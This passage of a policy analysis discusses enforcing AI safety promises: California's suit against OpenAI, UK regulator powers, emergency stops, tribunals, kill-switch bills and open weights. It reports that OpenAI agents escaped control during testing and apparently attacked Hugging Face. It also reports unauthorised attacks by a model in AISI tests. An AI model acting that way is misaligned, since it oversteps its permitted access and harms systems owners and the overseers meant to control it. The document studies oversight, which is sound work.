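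In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the total could be far higher if it counted every misleading message to a customer. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

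OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

#### The British equivalent

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company misled consumers, and to fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Its first cases under these powers were about online pricing and sales tactics, and it does not appear to have acted on an AI safety promise. According to ITPro, the ICO told Reuters in the summer that it was monitoring the AI hacking incidents. However, the ICO's powers concern personal data.

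The CMA would have to show that the promise was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. This would be much easier for a statement on the sales page that independent experts test every model before release than for a threshold in a safety framework, which few people who pay for a chatbot have read. The wording of the promise also matters. The consumer regulations of 2008, since replaced by an Act, treated breaking a code of conduct as misleading only if the company had told customers it was bound by the code and the commitment was firm, verifiable and "not aspirational". Most of the Dumfries House Principles would not meet these conditions.

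### What would justify stopping a model

The regulator that the business committee wants could pause training and testing, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Each of these actions requires different evidence.

A regulator can justify a pause in testing with fairly simple evidence. If an agent has already entered a computer system without permission, the regulator doesn't have to predict anything. By 20 July, OpenAI knew its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a regulator could reasonably have stopped similar tests until the company showed how it would contain future ones.

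To prohibit a release, a regulator has to predict what customers will do with the model. AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks came from tests with the cyber filters off. If a regulator had received those results before the launch, they would have justified a delay of a week or two while AISI repeated the tests with the filters on, but not a ban.

A pause in training is the hardest response to support with evidence, because the model is unfinished. The regulator would have to test saved intermediate versions and study the company's own forecasts. But the developer can save the model and resume later, so a mistaken pause mostly wastes time and computing. If a run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, two idle weeks would cost about $67 million, which is a large loss but one a frontier developer could survive.

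Officials could often use a milder measure. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer, told TechTarget that American lawmakers want a graduated response in which a company might first slow a system down. A British regulator could limit the number of users, switch off internet access for agents, or confine a model to approved customers.

#### Appeals

The committee says companies are entitled to know what right of challenge they have. Workplace safety law offers a working model. An employer can appeal to a tribunal against an HSE inspector's ban on dangerous work, but the ban stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it.

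In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that such a tribunal may consider evidence the inspector did not have when making the decision. An inspector had stopped the use of corroded stairways to the helicopter deck of a Chevron platform in the North Sea. Chevron later had the metal tested and found that it was strong enough, and the court allowed the tribunal to take those tests into account. This is a sensible rule for AI, where the first test of a new model may well be wrong. It lets the regulator act quickly on incomplete evidence without holding the company to a decision that later tests show was mistaken.

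An AI Act could let the regulator impose a 14-day emergency stop, with written reasons, and give the company the right to a tribunal hearing within seven days. To extend the stop, the regulator would have to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. The tribunal would need members with technical expertise and closed sessions for evidence that could help an attacker.

#### Making a company obey

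A bill in the US House of Representatives would let the homeland security secretary order an emergency shutdown after consulting the director of national intelligence and others, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Disobeying could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to the office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

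A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day. If the order closed its whole business, obeying would cost it four times as much as paying the daily penalty. The penalty would exceed the lost revenue only for companies with revenue below about $7.3 billion a year. An order to withdraw a single model would cost far less to obey, so the penalty might be enough to make a company comply. A British Act should still let the regulator seek a court injunction, because directors who defy a court can go to prison.

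#### Developers abroad and public weights

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that they are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British order could stop a Californian company from serving British customers but could not shut down its computers in America. American courts do have that power. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that some of the eight states that sued in October want a court to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A British regulator with good evidence against an American developer might therefore achieve more by sharing it with an American attorney general than by issuing its own order.

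A stop power is even less effective once a model's weights are public. The regulator could order British hosting companies to remove the files and forbid British firms from selling services based on them. But if people had downloaded the weights 10,000 times and the authorities deleted 99 per cent of the copies, 100 would remain, and anyone who had one could share it again. For open-weight models, the power is useful only before release, so the regulator should need less evidence to impose a short delay on them than on a model the developer can later switch off.

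### Would companies promise less?

Companies may respond to enforcement by making fewer or vaguer promises. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to have every model tested by outsiders. It thinks the improved reputation would be worth £2 million, but that it would have a 10 per cent chance of accidentally missing a test and paying a £50 million fine. The expected fine is £5 million, so the company would do better not to make the promise.

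There is some evidence that this happens. Meta did not sign the EU's Code, and xAI signed only one chapter. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as the reason, and there is no public evidence that the law influenced the decision. SB 53 makes it fairly easy to retreat from commitments, because a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

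Enforcement may also make companies less open. California's case relies partly on incidents that OpenAI reported itself, and on OpenAI's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another company's lawyers might decide it is safer not to look for such problems, or not to write them down.

Losing some of these promises would not matter much. The median score for companies' frameworks in 2025 was about 18 per cent, which suggests they weren't promising much before enforcement began. A promise that a company drops as soon as someone can enforce it never gave much protection, and once it was dropped, customers and ministers would at least know not to rely on it.

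A better reply is that the law can set a minimum. If an Act requires every frontier developer to test for certain dangers and stay below limits set by ministers, a company gains nothing by deleting those tests from its framework. The EU does this to some extent, since a developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 mostly leaves the level of safety to the company, so the objection is much stronger against it than against a statute that sets its own limits.

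The regulator needs to be more lenient about promises that go beyond the minimum. It could let companies label some statements as aims, which they would have to report on but could miss without a fine. Companies should not be able to relabel a commitment as an aim after breaking it. The regulator could also reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment. In the earlier example, the promise would be worth making again if the company paid nothing for a missed test that it reported within a week. The company would still have to pay if it hid the missed test.

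Governments can also ask for binding promises when a company wants something from them. In 2025 OpenAI needed California's clearance to restructure. Attorney General Rob Bonta gave it under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). British ministers could attach similar terms to government contracts. Developers that wanted those contracts would have a commercial reason to promise more, and the government could enforce their promises without waiting for an AI Act.
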